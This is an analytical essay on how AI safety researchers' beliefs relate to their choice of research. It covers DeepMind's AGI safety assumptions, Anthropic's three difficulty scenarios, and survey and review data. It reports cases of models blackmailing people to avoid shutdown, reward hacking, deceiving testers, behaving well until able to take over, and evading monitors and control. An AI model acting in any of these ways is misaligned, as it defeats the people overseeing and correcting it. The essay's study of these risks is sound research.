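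Shah's main reason for doubt is that he expects companies to run reinforcement learning over tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, not a year. He thinks a model trained that way would most naturally learn to cheat for a good score by the end of the week, which doesn't require taking over the world. He accepts that the habit could spread to longer goals but doesn't expect it to. Hubinger thinks companies have a strong commercial reason to train on longer tasks, and sees them moving in that direction. The disagreement is partly about how long future training tasks will be, and companies could do a lot to settle it by publishing how long their tasks are.

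Leike and Hubinger disagree more about how much of the work of aligning a superintelligence people must do themselves than about how hard that work is. Leike wrote in January 2026 that he was more optimistic than ever. Simple changes to training had cut some bad behaviour, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to almost nothing in Anthropic's newer models. He accepts that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but wants to leave most of that work to a trustworthy automated researcher of roughly human ability, because people could still read and check what it does.

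Hubinger calls this a very good plan but gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts. The automated researcher must itself be aligned, which might require solving some of those parts first, and there may be too little time left once it exists. A commenter on Leike's essay argued that human scientists make different mistakes and catch each other's, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake and miss it.

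An experiment supports part of Leike's case. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each behaviour already had a public benchmark, so the agents could check their progress. Leike reports little progress on tasks that depend on judgement and have no clear score. He counts alignment research among these tasks, though he thinks researchers can make many parts of it measurable.

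In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Leike had set out his route through automated research eight months earlier, so he and Hubinger may differ over what counts as a plan. The DeepMind raters had the same trouble with Yudkowsky's claim about plans in 2022, and one wrote that the answer "depends on what is meant by a 'plan'".

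## Whether AGI will be built like today's AI

Hubinger, Leike and Shah disagree about how hard it will be to align very capable systems, but all three work on language models. The belief explanation implies that they and other prosaic researchers study these models because they expect developers to build AGI in much the same way as today's language models.

Testing this requires separating forecasts from planning assumptions. Someone who forecasts paradigm continuity thinks AGI will probably come from methods like today's. But a researcher can also assume paradigm continuity for planning without expecting it, just as an engineer can design a bridge to survive an earthquake without predicting one. Conditional bets on today's methods rest on this kind of planning assumption. Approximate continuity is a separate idea that concerns jumps in capability.

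### Seventeen interviews

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and published a summary in 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, defining it as AI that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work. Seven thought it would not be radically different from the language models of the time, although it would need better training and extra software to help it carry out plans. Four leaned towards something quite different. McLean counted the other six on neither side, and did not raise every topic with everyone.

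Two of the seven thought the field should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI. Researchers can study how a language model goes wrong, but they can't run experiments on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. McLean compares this to watching out for a truck heading towards you, even though heart disease is more likely to kill you. These two may also have expected AGI to come from language models, but their plans did not depend on it. Hubinger, another interviewee, suggested that what kind of AI first reached human level wasn't very important strategically.

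Those who doubted that AGI would be built like today's AI had technical reasons. Gleave thought that developers might run out of training data before AI reached human level, and would then need a system that learned more efficiently. He was also unsure whether training on short tasks, such as a textbook maths problem, could teach a model to do long ones, such as writing the textbook. Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. Ryan Greenblatt thought that a transformative model might have to reason in something other than language. David Krueger expected it to include many components that nobody had invented yet.

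Most of these people do not do foundational research. Greenblatt works on AI control, and Krueger is a machine-learning academic. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does much of its work on existing AI systems. He had similar doubts in 2019 but has done empirical work throughout.

Their doubts were fairly narrow, however. Krueger gave a 60–80% chance that developers will build human-level AI mainly with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Three of the four people who discussed neural networks expected human-level AI to use them in some form. A researcher who thinks language models will fall short can still expect experiments on them to teach something about later neural networks.

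McLean called his sample a loose collection and warned against treating the results as a systematic survey. The people he quotes on this question mostly do empirical work, so the interviews can't show whether foundational researchers doubt language models more often. They do show that people can doubt language models without going into theoretical work.

### Google DeepMind's derivation

Google DeepMind has published the fullest account of how a developer gets from assumptions to a choice of research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out five assumptions about how AGI will arrive and explains what each implies for their work. The 30 authors, who include Nanda, Krakovna and Legg, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

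| Assumption | What the authors choose because of it | Their view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current paradigm | Train and monitor systems with a signal that tells good actions from bad ones | Solid, though paradigm shifts do happen |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | Use AI to help people judge AI | No principled argument for a ceiling |
| AGI is plausible by 2030 | Prefer mitigations that fit the current training pipeline | Forecasts vary widely |
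| Automated research may speed up progress enormously | Hand more safety work to AI | Plausible but inconclusive |
| Capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs | Test on current systems and put off risks from far more capable ones | Relatively robust |

DeepMind turns away from foundational research because it wants to have something ready by 2030. Shah and colleagues accept that some approaches could offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but write that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". They want an "anytime" approach, with mitigations that a company could quickly add to its current methods whenever it needed them. They acknowledge that such mitigations are more ad hoc and have rough edges.

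This argument doesn't require a forecast of AGI by 2030. The authors say they are highly uncertain, and the forecasts they review include one with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2040, and a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047. A company whose best guess was 2047 would still want a plan for 2030 if it thought that date possible. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) likewise claim only that AGI "could be here within the coming years" in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement of the paper.

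Shah and colleagues think it is worth investing in slower research that could provide more safety, such as agent foundations and formal methods. They defend their own focus as appropriate for the main safety approach of a company building frontier AI. A theorist could accept all five assumptions and keep proving theorems, reasoning that DeepMind is already preparing for an early AGI.

Individual authors need not believe everything the team plans for. Alex Turner, a core contributor to the paper and one of McLean's interviewees, said in his interview that many of the assumptions behind the story of a takeover by misaligned AI no longer held, and that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had asked it to. About a year later, he helped write this plan, which treats misalignment as one of its two main problems.

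### How sure DeepMind is about the paradigm

Shah and colleagues give two kinds of reason for assuming the current paradigm. They forecast that it is the most plausible route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future. They also argue that nobody could plan without some basic model of how developers will build AI, a reason that would hold even if the forecast were shaky.

They base the forecast on growth in the inputs to AI. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. They cite an analysis concluding that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. The analysis covered supplies of power, chips and data, and the minimum time a huge network takes to process each batch of training data. Better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

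The authors become less confident as their argument proceeds. They are sure that growing inputs drove past progress, and they find solid evidence that inputs could keep growing at recent rates until 2030. They claim only reasonable support for the most important step, that more inputs will lead to much more capable AI. They give no probability for the assumption as a whole.

They also consider how they might be wrong. If the current paradigm stalls before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will no longer be needed, but most of the danger will also be gone, and they say the plan would fail "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaces the current one, the danger will remain but many of their plans will no longer be appropriate, and they would have to reconsider their whole approach.

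A stall in language model progress would be reassuring only while it lasted. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to come late because it needs many ideas that people don't yet have. On that view, a different approach would replace language models after a stall, and DeepMind's plan handles that case worst. The choice between prosaic and foundational work therefore depends more on how likely a replacement is, and how soon it would come, than on how likely language models are to stall.

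### What counts as the current paradigm

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from how broadly people define the paradigm. Shah and colleagues define it as scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. This definition covers AlphaGo as well as language models, so Filan's comparison doesn't count against the assumption as they define it. Their two examples outside the paradigm are systems that barely learn and computer emulations of human minds.

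Even AI companies use the word "paradigm" differently. OpenAI's early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* refers to "the new paradigm of chain-of-thought models", which reason in writing before they answer. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind regard the same models as chatbots with somewhat higher capabilities. If a survey asked whether AGI would come from the current paradigm, DeepMind could answer yes and OpenAI no about the same system.

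Steven Byrnes, a physicist who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, does base his research on doubts about the current paradigm. He expects a qualitatively different kind of AI, "brain-like AGI", to succeed language models, and he works on how to align it. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Shapira interviewed him about why this AI would be much less friendly than today's Claude. They also discussed the rise of AI agents, which had not persuaded Byrnes that AI would stay on its present course.

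Byrnes may agree with DeepMind about the paradigm as DeepMind defines it. The AI he envisions would learn a model of the world and plan how to get reward, so it would both learn and search. One researcher who disputes Byrnes's conclusions compares this AI to MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and video games without being given the rules. This researcher thinks language models and MuZero belong to the same machine-learning paradigm, and that most safety techniques would transfer between them. Developers would probably also use language models as components of the new AI. They would build a weaker version before the full AGI, so researchers would get some warning.

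Foundational researchers don't all share Byrnes's forecast. Demski expects developers to overcome the current limits of language models, and MIRI turned to theory partly because it feared AGI built with gradient descent.

### Fast progress without jumps

As Shah pointed out, AI progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to explain how automated research could bring this about. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

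(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Better software now means more research effort, so I = cA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1).

If the ratio λ/β is above 1, software improves at an ever faster rate, and in the model its efficiency becomes infinite within a finite time. If the ratio is below 1, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. One cited study estimated the ratio at 0.83 for chess programs, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to rule out a ratio above 1. Its median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model overstates the speed of progress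 by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and understates it by ignoring that companies would keep buying computers.

In this model, software still improves smoothly as research effort grows. Four of McLean's interviewees thought a very fast transition likely, and Krueger found it highly plausible that the transition would take less than a month. Neither view contradicts DeepMind's assumption.

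The assumption lets DeepMind test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. It also lets the team put off problems it can't yet study, including most risks specific to superintelligence. Shah has said that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He also gave 80,000 Hours an example of when planning further ahead would have backfired. A few years ago, people favored adding alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with it. Many now prefer to filter it out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to learn how to evade safeguards.

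Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are rare, confined to narrow abilities, and don't take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. They found only a few examples of such a leap. GPT-3 made one on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 made another on a test designed to trip up language models. Each leap involved an increase in computing power of roughly ten times or more, which is larger than the usual increase between models.

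Scores on broad tests are easier to predict, but only roughly. One study the authors cite could predict them to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. An error that large could be the difference between a model that fails at most tasks and one that succeeds at most of them, so DeepMind would need wide safety margins. The authors also worry that someone outside a company might find a new way of using a model it has already released, which would suddenly give many users access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

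Alignment methods might stop working even if AI progress is smooth. Shah told 80,000 Hours that at some point AI will go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that an AI that knew where that point was might behave well until it got there. Its behaviour could then change abruptly. Shah still expects researchers to see many of the underlying problems early, such as the difficulty of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers.

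The DeepMind paper relies partly on debate between AI systems, a method Irving has worked on. One reader of the paper didn't think any result on current models could show that debate would still work for AGI. A defender of the method replied that there are theorems showing, roughly, that honesty is always a winning strategy if the models are capable enough. But the defender conceded that the theorems mostly don't show that honesty is the only winning strategy, and that training may not produce the behaviour they describe.

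### OpenAI's version

In its statement, OpenAI also bases its approach to safety on a belief about how continuous AI progress will be. The company writes that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the safe course was to treat each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant, as OpenAI says it did when it held back the language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasons that people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

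DeepMind and OpenAI both see continuity as a reason to learn from systems in use, but OpenAI relies more heavily on this reasoning to justify releasing them. OpenAI doesn't commit to paradigm continuity, though. It is cautious about assuming "alignment by default" and warns that lessons from one training method may not hold for another. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, argues that empirical research is also useful because the results could help the world decide whether to slow AI development.

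Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the statement nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI cites GPT-2 as an example of a change of belief that led to a change of practice. But it released GPT-2 in stages over 2019, starting with a small version, which looks a lot like the iterative approach it now attributes to its later view.

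MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives only one researcher's views, objects that OpenAI treats "continuous" as if it meant slow or safe. The essay does not defend discontinuity. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend you would have drawn from past data. OpenAI also expects AI to change the world more than the past five centuries have, starting within a few years, and knowing this in advance would not make the change manageable.

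The author also objects to OpenAI's hope that more intelligent AI will help to align superintelligence. An AI capable enough to solve alignment might already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels are. Smooth progress would help only if AI could solve alignment well before it could cause a catastrophe. The two sides would still disagree about difficulty even if they agreed on how developers will build AGI.

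### Today's methods with a worst-case standard

People who expect AGI to be built like today's AI can also require alignment methods to work in the worst case, not just on average. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, set that standard for a problem about ordinary machine learning. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras, so people want the AI to tell them whether it thinks the diamond is still there. The researchers would propose a way of training the AI to report what it knows, then reject the proposal if they found even one plausible situation in which the AI would learn to tell people what they expected to hear.

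This is theoretical work about systems trained by gradient descent, so it fits neither half of the usual division. DeepMind cites the problem but doesn't hold itself to the same standard. Shah and colleagues accept that overseeing a more capable AI faces serious theoretical obstacles in the worst case, but argue that people would still have enough advantages to oversee a moderately more capable system, even if the approach failed for superintelligence. The two groups differ in how much they demand of a method, so they can agree completely about the paradigm.

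DeepMind also uses a worst-case standard in part of its plan. Its first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Its second is AI control, which treats the model as an untrusted insider with limited access to sensitive systems. To test these safeguards, a team trains or prompts a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage and checks whether it succeeds. The same 30 authors, with the same five assumptions, therefore recommend both kinds of research.

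### What 2026 adds

Progress in 2026 has made a stall before 2030 look less likely. The strongest models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and most forecasters underestimated how fast they would improve. A lack of training data, which Gleave worried about in 2024, has not stopped that improvement so far. People who chose foundational research mainly because they expected language models to stall soon now have less reason to pursue it.

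The chance that something will replace the current paradigm is harder to judge, because two of DeepMind's assumptions are in tension. Shah and colleagues defend paradigm continuity over about five years, partly by extrapolating from recent rates of progress. But they also cite an estimate that AI is more likely than not to produce at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. At that pace, five years could contain 50 years' worth of research, enough for a field to abandon its methods. They expect automated researchers to do similar work to human ones, at least for the foreseeable future. If so, AI systems built with the current paradigm may well develop its replacement.

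The evidence on approximate continuity is mixed because the inputs are hard to measure. Taken at face value, METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration fits DeepMind's assumptions well, since progress sped up because research effort did. But if people infer AI's contribution to research effort from the speedup in progress, no acceleration could count as a jump. A fair test needs a separate measure of how much research AI does.

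Steady improvement can also look like a jump to people who use AI. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 5% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish about 61%. Something like this may explain why AI agents seemed too unreliable to use for much of 2025 and were handling whole programming projects soon afterwards. Shah and colleagues recognise that the abilities people care about often jump in the way the share of finished projects does here, and that researchers may find a measure that improves smoothly only after the jump has surprised them.

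DeepMind's plan also depends on safety research speeding up along with capabilities, and the authors expected AI to accelerate both at roughly similar rates in the near future. So far, automated researchers have done well mainly on alignment problems with a clear score. If that limit persists, capabilities could advance faster than safety research even without a jump relative to their inputs. Researchers who want to start slow theoretical work early would then have a reason that doesn't depend on a new paradigm.

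## Planning for easy and hard cases at once

Researchers at Google DeepMind start from one set of assumptions and recommend both training an aligned model and guarding against a misaligned one. An organisation can also spread its staff over several methods because it doesn't know how hard alignment will be. This is a research portfolio, by analogy with an investor who holds many shares instead of one.

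A portfolio of approaches makes it much harder to infer researchers' beliefs from their methods. A company may pay one person to adjust a model's outputs and another to reverse-engineer the model, and justify both jobs with the same estimate of how difficult alignment is, so you can't tell from their methods whether the two disagree.

### One belief, several methods

The decision rule used earlier to compare prosaic and foundational work picks one best method for each researcher, because every hour in the worked example is equally valuable, however many people already do the same thing. But the tenth person on a neglected problem probably achieves more than the five-hundredth on a popular one, so an organisation with hundreds of staff should usually split them between methods, even if they all agree about the future.

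Suppose that each doubling of the budget for some level of difficulty does the same amount of good, G, if alignment turns out to be that hard. If P is the probability of that level, the best plan gives each level a share of the budget proportional to P × G. Here are two organisations that follow this plan:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard but solvable | Alignment is nearly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
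| Organisation A: probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Organisation A: good done per doubling | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Organisation A: share of budget | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Organisation B: probability | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Organisation B: good done per doubling | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Organisation B: share of budget | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Organisation B is far more pessimistic than Organisation A, but the two would hire the same people for the same projects. B spends only a fifth of its budget on the case it considers most likely because it expects work there to achieve little. An outsider who knows the budgets can work out the relative sizes of P × G, the probability of each case times the gain from working on it, but not P itself.

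### Anthropic's three scenarios

The best-known real portfolio is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that some safety researchers have a strong opinion about the nature of AI risk, but that in its own experience even near-future systems are very hard to predict. It described three scenarios for how hard it could be to make advanced AI safe, from very easy to impossible, and planned for all of them.

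Anthropic also divides its safety research in two. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from an AI's judgement of whether its answers follow a written list of principles. "Alignment science" checks whether models really are aligned and whether the training methods will keep working on more capable models.

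| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do | Research that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as human feedback and Constitutional AI, are already largely enough | Bring forward the benefits of AI, and perhaps turn to policy problems | Alignment capabilities |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems | Improving methods like Constitutional AI at the easier end, reverse engineering at the harder end |
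| Pessimistic | Safety is essentially unsolvable | Collect evidence that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and sound the alarm | Alignment science |

Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, thinks alignment is possible in principle, so his view is less extreme than the pessimistic scenario. It fits better into what Anthropic calls a "near-pessimistic" scenario, where the world would put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

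Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios, but it estimated in a footnote that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was more than 10%. When a reader asked how likely each scenario was, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official distribution but said that staff views averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning roughly equal weight on each. Some colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic. The employee called a chance of about 33% of being in the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying".

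The employee said that Anthropic's research was, in some ways, more invested in optimistic scenarios at that point, mostly because of what the work could achieve rather than how likely those scenarios seemed. In a fairly easy world, a good project might raise the chance of things going well from, say, 20% to 30%, which made such work the most efficient use of extra effort. Trying the simplest methods first also teaches researchers a lot and gives them a baseline for judging harder ones. In many pessimistic scenarios, easy methods seem to work and then fail abruptly, so researchers need those methods before they can study how they fail.

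This is better evidence about the belief explanation than most of what researchers say about their motives, because it covers both roughly what staff believed and where their effort went. If the explanation were right, people would concentrate on the difficulty they consider most likely. Anthropic's staff, on average, considered no difficulty most likely and still favoured some kinds of work. However, this is only one employee's loose summary. In the same answer, the employee recommends work on "medium difficulty" scenarios, and Anthropic's post puts most weight on intermediate scenarios, where the company thinks safety research would make the most difference.

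The employee also expected Anthropic to take on more projects for pessimistic scenarios as it made progress on the optimistic ones. If the company later moved staff to projects for its most pessimistic scenario, an outsider might conclude that its leaders had become more worried, when they had only finished more of the easy work.

### Which scenario the evidence favours

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until AI became very powerful. A model that passes very hard tests for bad behaviour could be aligned, or it could be good at deceiving its testers. Say you start out thinking the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely. You expect models to pass the tests 90% of the time in the optimistic scenario, 60% in the intermediate one, and 90% in the pessimistic one, where they pass by deceiving the testers.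 After a pass, the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios each rise to 37.5% and the intermediate one falls to 25%, so the result doesn't help you tell the optimistic scenario from the pessimistic one.

Anthropic hoped to tell the two extremes apart mainly through interpretability, which it called a big, risky bet. It thought that telling them apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. The employee also suggested that researchers might catch deception in weaker models, or in strong ones early in training, because these may try to deceive people before they can do it well. Researchers could also deliberately supervise a weak model too lightly, see whether it becomes misaligned, and measure how the result changes with the model's ability and the amount of supervision.

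Statements by Anthropic's researchers since 2025 mostly fit the intermediate scenario. Hubinger draws a comparison with the Apollo program, a very large effort that succeeded, while Leike has become more optimistic but still thinks that aligning superintelligence may be extremely difficult. These are the opinions of two people at a company where opinions ranged widely from the start, and placing them in the 2023 scenarios is an interpretation.

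Outside Anthropic, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives one researcher's intuition that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Developers still haven't fully solved adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model well behaved when someone tries to make it misbehave. If this is right, it counts against Anthropic's optimistic scenario, in which existing methods are already largely enough. It doesn't rule out the pessimistic scenario, because models that deceive their testers would also score well.

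### Can a portfolio justify any plan?

One reader objected in a comment on Anthropic's post that the right actions in an optimistic scenario often conflict with those in a pessimistic one. Rapidly building larger models is fine if alignment is easy, but very dangerous if alignment is nearly impossible or if deception appears abruptly. A company can't hedge between these cases the way an investor can by owning shares in two rival firms, because it either trains a frontier model or doesn't.

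The reader's charitable interpretation of the uniform prior was that Anthropic took every viewpoint seriously. The uncharitable one was that Anthropic had "enough free parameters and wiggle room" to conclude that scaling up models was good whatever anyone argued, because it could always appeal to a different scenario. Even for pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic planned to keep building and sound the alarm, and the reader thought it had explained very little about how the alarm would work.

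The reader's main example was arithmetic. Models had gone from almost no correct answers on three-digit addition to about 80% after a slight increase in size, and nobody could predict such changes. A cautious company that wanted to learn from experiments would therefore stop scaling until it had worked out how abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026 another commenter called this a missed opportunity, since the next gains in capability will probably be less clear-cut than a new arithmetic skill, which would make the same research much harder now.

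There is also a selection problem, as a commenter pointed out. If several organisations estimate the difficulty of alignment sensibly but with some random error, those that end up too optimistic will be the most willing to accept faster AI progress in exchange for better odds in medium-difficulty worlds. The most mistaken organisation could then build the most dangerous systems, even if each organisation's portfolio looks reasonable to it.

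In the post, Anthropic argued for frontier models on the grounds that many of the most serious problems might appear only in near-human systems, that methods such as debate work only on large models, and that people would need large models to produce convincing evidence of their dangers. The employee who answered questions accepted that abrupt changes were very possible but expected some continuity, since even gains that looked sudden tended to take place over roughly tenfold increases in computing power. A sympathetic reader thought that most opponents of the portfolio were either more confident in the pessimistic scenario or had a favourite research agenda, and that the approach seemed reasonable for someone unsure about difficulty.

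That defence works well for research budgets, which a company can divide as finely as it likes. It doesn't answer the objection about frontier models, because a company can't divide the decision to train one in the same way. A better reply would be for the company to state in advance what evidence would make it stop. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Such a commitment limits what the company may do even if its staff never agree on a scenario.

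The objection also applies to the belief explanation. If a company would choose the same plan whatever it believed about difficulty, its plan can't be evidence of what it believes.

### The field as a portfolio

According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Anthropic had separate teams by 2025 for AI control, interpretability and the character of its models, among others, so its staff did both worst-case and average-case work.

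Arb Research applies the same labels across the field, giving most research programmes a target case and a general approach. Engineering programmes aim to make models behave better. Behavioural research studies what models do, and cognitive research studies how they think, or how an idealised mind would. A few programmes count as maths or philosophy. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025 and has 74 programmes, besides its entries for companies.

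The table below is a new count of those programmes. It counts six kinds of iterative alignment separately, all under the engineering label. Iterative alignment is Arb Research's name for adjusting models' outputs. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, have their own row, as does work on groups of AI systems, regardless of approach.

| Approach | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | Mixed or no target case | Total |
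|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Behavioural | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| Maths or philosophy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two approaches combined | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Varied or unsorted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Groups of AI systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| All programmes | 25 | 19 | 18 | 12 | 74 |

Engineering programmes mostly target the average case. Of the 18 cognitive programmes with a single target case, 16 target the pessimistic or worst case. The one cognitive programme without a target case is *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), whose researchers use simple tools on concrete safety problems rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

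Theoretical work clusters at the pessimistic end. Arb Research labels six of the nine programmes in its theory section, which includes agent foundations, as worst-case and the other three as pessimistic. Of the 53 other programmes with a single target case, 28 (53%) have one of those two labels. But most worst-case work is not theory. Of the 18 worst-case programmes, 12 are outside the theory section, including control, reverse engineering, and tests of whether models can hide secret messages in their outputs.

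The count also gives a programme with three researchers the same weight as one with a hundred. Arb Research's staff estimates for eight of the nine theory programmes add up to between 14 and 73 full-time equivalents, compared with more than 500 for iterative alignment. Measured by staff, the field puts far more effort into average-case engineering than into theory.

### What the labels measure

Target cases are the reviewers' own judgements, which the review's *Methodology* page describes as a "best guess" about each programme's "implied optimism". The reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best, but didn't ask the people in each programme how hard they thought alignment was.

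The reviewers took their categories from Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo wanted a better way to separate alignment research from capabilities research. He used worst-case focus to mean trying to prevent rare misbehaviour, especially when a model predicts that nobody will notice, instead of improving its usual performance. The case a researcher targets has little to do with optimism in this scheme, since someone could work on rare failures while expecting alignment to be fairly easy.

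Ngo called the placement of each field "inherently subjective", and his own choices differ from Arb Research's. He put reinforcement learning from human feedback in the pessimistic column, while Arb Research labels the programmes that use such methods average-case. He also called mechanistic interpretability pessimistic, but Arb Research labels reverse engineering, its most ambitious form, worst-case. Labels have also changed between editions. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the target case for capability evaluations as both optimistic and pessimistic, and the next edition listed it as average.

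The categories themselves may also partly explain why theory clusters at the pessimistic end. Agent foundations is Ngo's central example of cognitive, worst-case research, so reviewers who use his categories will naturally place similar theory there. The pattern would be more informative if the reviewers had judged which case the research targets without knowing its method.

One reader of Ngo's post suggested replacing the average and worst cases with "fragile" and "robust" methods. Fragile methods are good enough if you can fail, fix the system and try again, while robust methods are necessary if even one failure is unacceptable. These labels would match a real disagreement about difficulty more closely, since Yudkowsky expects only one chance and Christiano expects to learn a good deal beforehand. But you still couldn't tell from them what a particular researcher believed, because a person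 can build robust methods as a precaution.

Some researchers also work on programmes that target different cases. Arb Research lists Rohin Shah under both debate, which it labels worst-case, and adjusting models after their main training, which it labels average-case. Inferring Shah's view of how hard alignment is from these labels would give two different answers.

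## Whether beliefs predict the research a person favours

A reviewer's label for a research programme is a poor guide to what the people in it believe. It is better to ask the same people which research they favour and what they expect from AI, then check whether their answers are correlated. AE Studio collected suitable data in 2024, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. The closest published results link support for theoretical research to impatience, and beliefs about AI to whether someone works on safety at all.

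### What alignment researchers favoured in 2024

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom had found the survey through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated how promising various research directions were, then predicted how the alignment community would rate them.

They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations. Other prosaic work, such as removing deception from models, came next. Plans to have AI solve alignment ranked lower, and theory ranked lowest. Theory included provably safe designs and corrigibility, the study of how to build an AI that lets people correct it. McLean's 17 interviewees had similar favourites. According to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), they were most excited about interpretability, governance research, and "black box"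 evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

AE Studio's respondents also rated statements about the field. Most did not agree that AGI would arrive within five years, though some of them may have been neutral rather than disagreeing. They generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They answered in spring 2024, and many forecasters have since moved their AGI forecasts earlier.

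Respondents predicted their colleagues' favourite research accurately, but they wrongly thought that most colleagues expected AGI within five years. Colleagues' work is easier to see than their beliefs, so an insider's description of a camp's timelines may be partly a guess based on the camp's work.

The on-track question is a weak measure of difficulty because the answer also depends on how soon AGI comes and how many people work on alignment. Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be, but they could still think the field will fall short.

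Most of the survey's respondents were under 30, and about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. One critic guessed that they were mostly junior people on the edge of the field. The organisers replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents who named an employer came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty other groups, but none named MIRI or Google DeepMind. Unless MIRI's staff answered without naming their employer, any foundational researchers in the survey were therefore mostly from elsewhere.

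### Why averages can't link belief to method

AE Studio's averages might look like evidence against the belief explanation, since researchers who mostly did not expect AGI soon favoured practical work. But averages for a whole group don't show which people gave which pair of answers. Suppose that a survey of 100 researchers finds 30 who expect AGI within five years and 20 who prefer theory. Those totals fit at least three very different situations:

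| Relation between timeline and method | Prefer theory, among the 30 who expect AGI soon | Prefer theory, among the 70 who do not |
|---|---|---|
| As the belief explanation predicts | 0 (0%) | 20 (29%) |
| No relation | 6 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| The opposite of what it predicts | 20 (67%) | 0 (0%) |

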